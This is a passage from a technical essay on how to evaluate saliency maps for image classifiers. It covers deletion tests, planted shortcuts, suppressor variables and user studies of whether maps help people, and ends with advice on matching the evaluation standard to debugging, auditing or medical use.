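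Strange images explain less of this mismatch than we might expect. The two single-patch tests differ only in the extra training, and Hesse and colleagues report a correlation of 0.89 between them, compared with about 0.64 between the usual test and the single-patch test on the original network. Most of Integrated Gradients' rise from 15th place to 5th came from removing one patch instead of many.

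A further experiment suggests why. The usual test computes a map once, for the full picture, and keeps using it even after removing most of the picture. When Hesse and colleagues computed a new map after every removal, the two versions of Integrated Gradients and gradient times input ranked highest. A method can therefore rank low on the usual test because its map describes the full picture rather than the parts that remain.

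The new ranking also changes little with the choice of fill, as long as the network was trained with that fill. The ranking with random values had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking for zeros, and the ranking with blur had a correlation of 0.96.

However, the drop from removing one patch is an incomplete standard when evidence is redundant. In the earlier picture where patch A or patch B is enough for the label, removing either alone has no effect, so all four patches count as equally unimportant. The standard also tests a copy of the network, so an auditor of the original would have to rely on the two being similar. They are similar, with an average difference of 0.049 in the probability of the target class, compared with 0.133 between the original ResNet-50 and VGG-16.

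The best method reached a correlation of only 0.255. The built-in maps of BagNet, a network that scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, reached 0.797. Single-patch effects describe such a network well because its patches hardly interact.

### Planted shortcuts

Planting a shortcut in real photographs provides a partly known answer. We train a classifier on pictures in which an irrelevant cue accompanies one class, as snow did with wolves or the white circle with sunglasses. Then we change only the cue and confirm that the predicted label changes with it. A faithful map should mark the cue.

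In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) used a biased classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. They compared the deletion scores of six methods with how well each method's maps helped people work out the classifier's behaviour. The deletion scores were a poor guide to usefulness, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. This evidence is indirect because the study measured people's success, not how much saliency fell on the background.

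The result also depends on the cue. A snowy background covers a large connected area, which suits a coarse method like Grad-CAM. A thin scratch on an X-ray might favour a more detailed method. Even if we know that the classifier uses the snow, it may also use the animal's muzzle, so we can't count every highlighted area on the animal as an error.

### A necessary pixel with no information about the class

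Benchmarks with known answers don't all use the same definition of importance. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, show the problem with two pixels. The class $z$ is either 1 or -1, and $\eta$ is noise that has nothing to do with the class:

$$x_1 = z + \eta, \qquad x_2 = \eta$$

The second pixel contains only noise, so on its own it gives no information about the class. But a model that computes $x_1 - x_2$ recovers $z$ perfectly, because the second pixel cancels the noise in the first. Statisticians call a variable like the second pixel a suppressor.

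Suppose the noise is -2, 0 or 2 with equal probability, and removing a pixel sets it to 0. A positive output means the model predicts class 1. For pictures of class 1, the model gives these outputs.

| Noise | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Full picture | $x_2$ removed | $x_1$ removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | -1 | -2 | 1 | -1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | -2 |

In the first row, removing $x_2$ changes the label, so the pixel is necessary. It is also sufficient in that picture, since $x_2$ alone gives an output of 2. Putting $x_2$ first in the pixel order improves the result on both tests, lowering the average output from 1 to 0 during deletion and raising it from 0 to 1 during insertion. Both scores are correct about this model, fill and picture, although $x_2$ has no statistical link to the class.

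Wilming and colleagues derive a general result for noise that the two pixels only partly share. If $c$ is the correlation between the noise in the two pixels, $s_1$ the spread of the noise in the first, and $\alpha$ the model's weight on the first, then removing the second pixel raises the model's squared error by

$$\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$$

This is above zero whenever the pixels share any noise, so a removal test will always give the suppressor some importance.

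Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) say in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors in photographs could include lighting, weather or an object that partly hides the main one. A classifier might use the brightness of a wall to correct the colour of a bird in front of it, even if the brightness is unrelated to the species.

#### Which truth a benchmark encodes

The image benchmark *XAI-TRIS* (2023) places shapes made of four squares at known locations and treats importance given to pure suppressors as an error. The single-part test on the birds and the single-patch test on photographs instead measure importance by the effect on the model. A map that marks $x_2$ would be wrong by the *XAI-TRIS* standard but right by the standard of the other two tests. If deletion disagrees with a benchmark like *XAI-TRIS*, we have to check whether the benchmark defines importance by the effect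 on the model or by the relation to the class before concluding that deletion is wrong.

Haufe and colleagues argue that faithfulness to the model is not enough for most purposes. They require any feature with non-zero importance to be statistically associated with the class, and point out that many popular methods fail this test, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and pixel removal itself. If a method fails it, a doctor who sees a map marking healthy tissue can't tell whether the model is making an error or correcting for noise.

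They also question whether a model "uses" a suppressor. If something in the world changes the noise, both pixels change together and the output stays the same, but if an experimenter edits only $x_2$, the output changes. These are different interventions. Deletion is the second kind, so it supports a claim about pixel values but not one about lighting or weather.

A claim that certain pixels were necessary to the classifier should be judged by their effect on the model, so the suppressor belongs on the map. People often go further and infer "these pixels show the disease" from "the model needed these pixels", and the objection of Haufe and colleagues is decisive against that inference. A different calculation addresses whether pixels show the disease. For linear models, Wilming and colleagues recommend none of the removal tests, but they show that the covariance between each pixel and the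 model's output gives $x_2$ an importance of exactly zero.

It is unclear how much this matters for photographs. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) found that various methods failed to reject suppressors in simulated data, but it notes that the effect of suppressors in practice is hard to estimate and may differ between fields. It recommends simulations that resemble the intended application.

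### Do better scores mean more useful maps?

Like Jacovi and Goldberg, *Less is More* (2025) would leave people out of the evaluation and rely on faithfulness scores. *AttributionLab* (2023) warns that people who judge maps by eye are prone to confirmation bias. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) adds that ratings are expensive and hard to reproduce. It also notes that someone who knows little about dogs may prefer a map of general dog features to one showing what distinguishes a bullmastiff.

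These objections apply mainly to asking people whether a map looks right. We can instead give people a task with a correct answer and measure whether the map helps.

#### Spotting wrong labels

In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to decide whether a ResNet-34 had labelled a picture correctly. Everyone saw the picture, the label and the network's confidence. Some also saw a saliency map, and others saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class. The test included ordinary pictures and pictures with small changes designed to fool the network. The table shows the participants' average accuracy.

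| Extra help | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Outline of the main object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM was hardly better than a map that contained no information about the classifier. On dog breeds, people did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or the similar pictures than with no extra help. Heatmaps did better on ordinary ImageNet pictures when Nguyen and colleagues weighted the results to match how often easy and hard cases occur. People with a heatmap then reached up to 88.8%, compared with 84.8% for people who saw only the classifier's confidence.

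The study compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a map overlaps a box around the object. The correlations ranged from -0.12 to 0.22, so overlap is a poor guide to usefulness. Nguyen and colleagues calculated them across 150 correctly labelled pictures in each dataset, not across methods, so it remains open whether such a measure could still pick the better method on average. The study is sometimes relevant to arguments about deletion, but it did not test deletion or insertion.

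They repeated the task with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six who used similar pictures averaged 76.7%. So even experts did worse with heatmaps, though the groups were too small to measure the difference precisely.

#### Predicting the classifier

Colin and colleagues tested deletion and insertion. They recruited 1,150 people and, after screening, kept about 240 for each of three tasks, with roughly 30 for each kind of map. Participants studied five pictures, each shown with the classifier's answer and a map, then predicted the classifier's answers for seven new pictures without maps. Each participant did this three times.

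In this design, an explanation is unlikely to score well just by looking plausible. In the husky task, half of the classifier's answers were wrong, so a participant who just named the animal would score 50%. A convincing map that marked the wrong cue would also lead people to wrong predictions on the new pictures.

The table shows people's accuracy relative to a group that saw no maps, averaged over the three rounds. An asterisk marks a significant improvement.

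| Map | Husky or wolf | Two leaf families | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map made without the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Maps helped with the first two tasks but not with the third. The first result confirms, with a stricter test, the earlier finding that maps can reveal a classifier's reliance on snow. In the final round, people who had seen Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the classifier's answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had seen no maps.

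The best method also changed with the task. Plain gradients were among the least useful methods for the wolves but among the most useful for the leaves. Colin and colleagues suggest that coarse maps suit a large cue like the background, while detailed maps suit leaf veins and edges. For the foxes, they suspect that knowing where to look wasn't enough, because a map can highlight an ear without showing whether its shape, colour or size mattered. The marked regions of the two fox species also looked very similar.

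Deletion, insertion and a third faithfulness score all predicted usefulness poorly. Colin and colleagues also saw signs that better deletion scores went with less useful maps. They plot these relationships but don't report correlation coefficients, and each task has only six methods. With six points, a correlation is significant at the 5% level only if its absolute value is above about 0.81. The study is good evidence that a deletion ranking can't replace a user test, but it can't rule out a moderate link between deletion scores and usefulness.

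The useful maps may have been more faithful than their deletion scores suggested, because deletion tends to reward scattered maps. So it doesn't follow that faithfulness makes maps less useful. The opposite error is also possible, since a faithful map that people can't read would score badly in a test with people, as in the dispute over SHAPE.

### Grading a map by the question

People may also fail to benefit because the map explains something other than what they wanted to know. In November 2025, Elisha and colleagues released a framework that sorts questions by whether they compare two options and whether they concern one class or a group. It has a separate score for each of four kinds of question, and every score is based on blacking out between 10% and 90% of the picture in the order given by the map.

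| Question | What the score measures as marked pixels disappear |
|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | The lead of "sports car" over "convertible", after removing pixels that favour "convertible" |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | The fall in "sports car" and the rise in the group's classes |
| Why a car? | The average fall across all classes of car |
| Why a car and not a truck? | The fall across cars and the rise across trucks |

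Elisha and colleagues adapted existing methods to each question and tested ten of them on four networks and three datasets. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which some of the same researchers had developed, came first on all four scores for every network and dataset. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, all four scores gave the same order: Iterated Integrated Attributions, Grad-CAM, Score-CAM, SHAP and Integrated Gradients. The questions may well need different maps, as the framework assumes, but the same method was best for all of them in these tests.

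The first score can reward a map that marks only useless pixels. If the classifier gives "sports car" 0.90 and "convertible" 0.05, such a map preserves the lead of 0.85 and does well. A random pixel order would show how much of each score is due to this effect, but the published comparison doesn't include one.

The scale of the group scores is also puzzling. The third formula averages the fall in probability over at least five classes whose probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so the score can't exceed 0.20. But the best published value for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is 46.17. If that is a percentage, the score is about 0.46, and the calculation must have differed from the printed formula.

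The framework starts from what users want to know, but Elisha and colleagues tested only classifiers. A study like Colin and colleagues' could show whether people who ask "Why not a convertible?" learn more from a comparative map.

### Matching the standard to the use

For debugging, planted shortcuts are the most relevant standard. An engineer who suspects that a classifier relies on hospital markings can train a copy to rely on them and see which explanation methods reveal it. The planted cue should resemble the suspected one in size and position, because a method that reveals a snowy background may miss a small label in a corner. The engineers who will read the maps should take part in the test, and some of them should work without maps for comparison. Once a map suggests that the original classifier relies on a cue, changing that cue directly is a better test than producing more maps.

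An audit usually has to establish what a particular deployed model responds to, so the right standard is the effect on the model, regardless of whether people find the map convincing. The birds and the single-patch test can help to exclude weak methods beforehand, but the evidence for the audit has to come from interventions on the deployed model. If a map marks a protected attribute such as skin colour, the attribute may be a suppressor, which the model uses to correct another measurement. The auditor can still report that changing those pixels changes the decision, but needs further evidence to claim that the model treats skin colour as a sign of the outcome.

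Anyone looking for tissue associated with a disease needs a benchmark that counts suppressors as errors, because a pixel can be necessary to an excellent classifier without being connected to the disease.

If an explanation method is meant to help doctors or other users make better decisions, it should be judged by how accurate their decisions are when they use it. It should be compared with showing them the classifier's confidence alone, similar training examples, or a map made without the classifier. A method that can't beat these alternatives isn't worth showing to users, even if it scores well on deletion and insertion.
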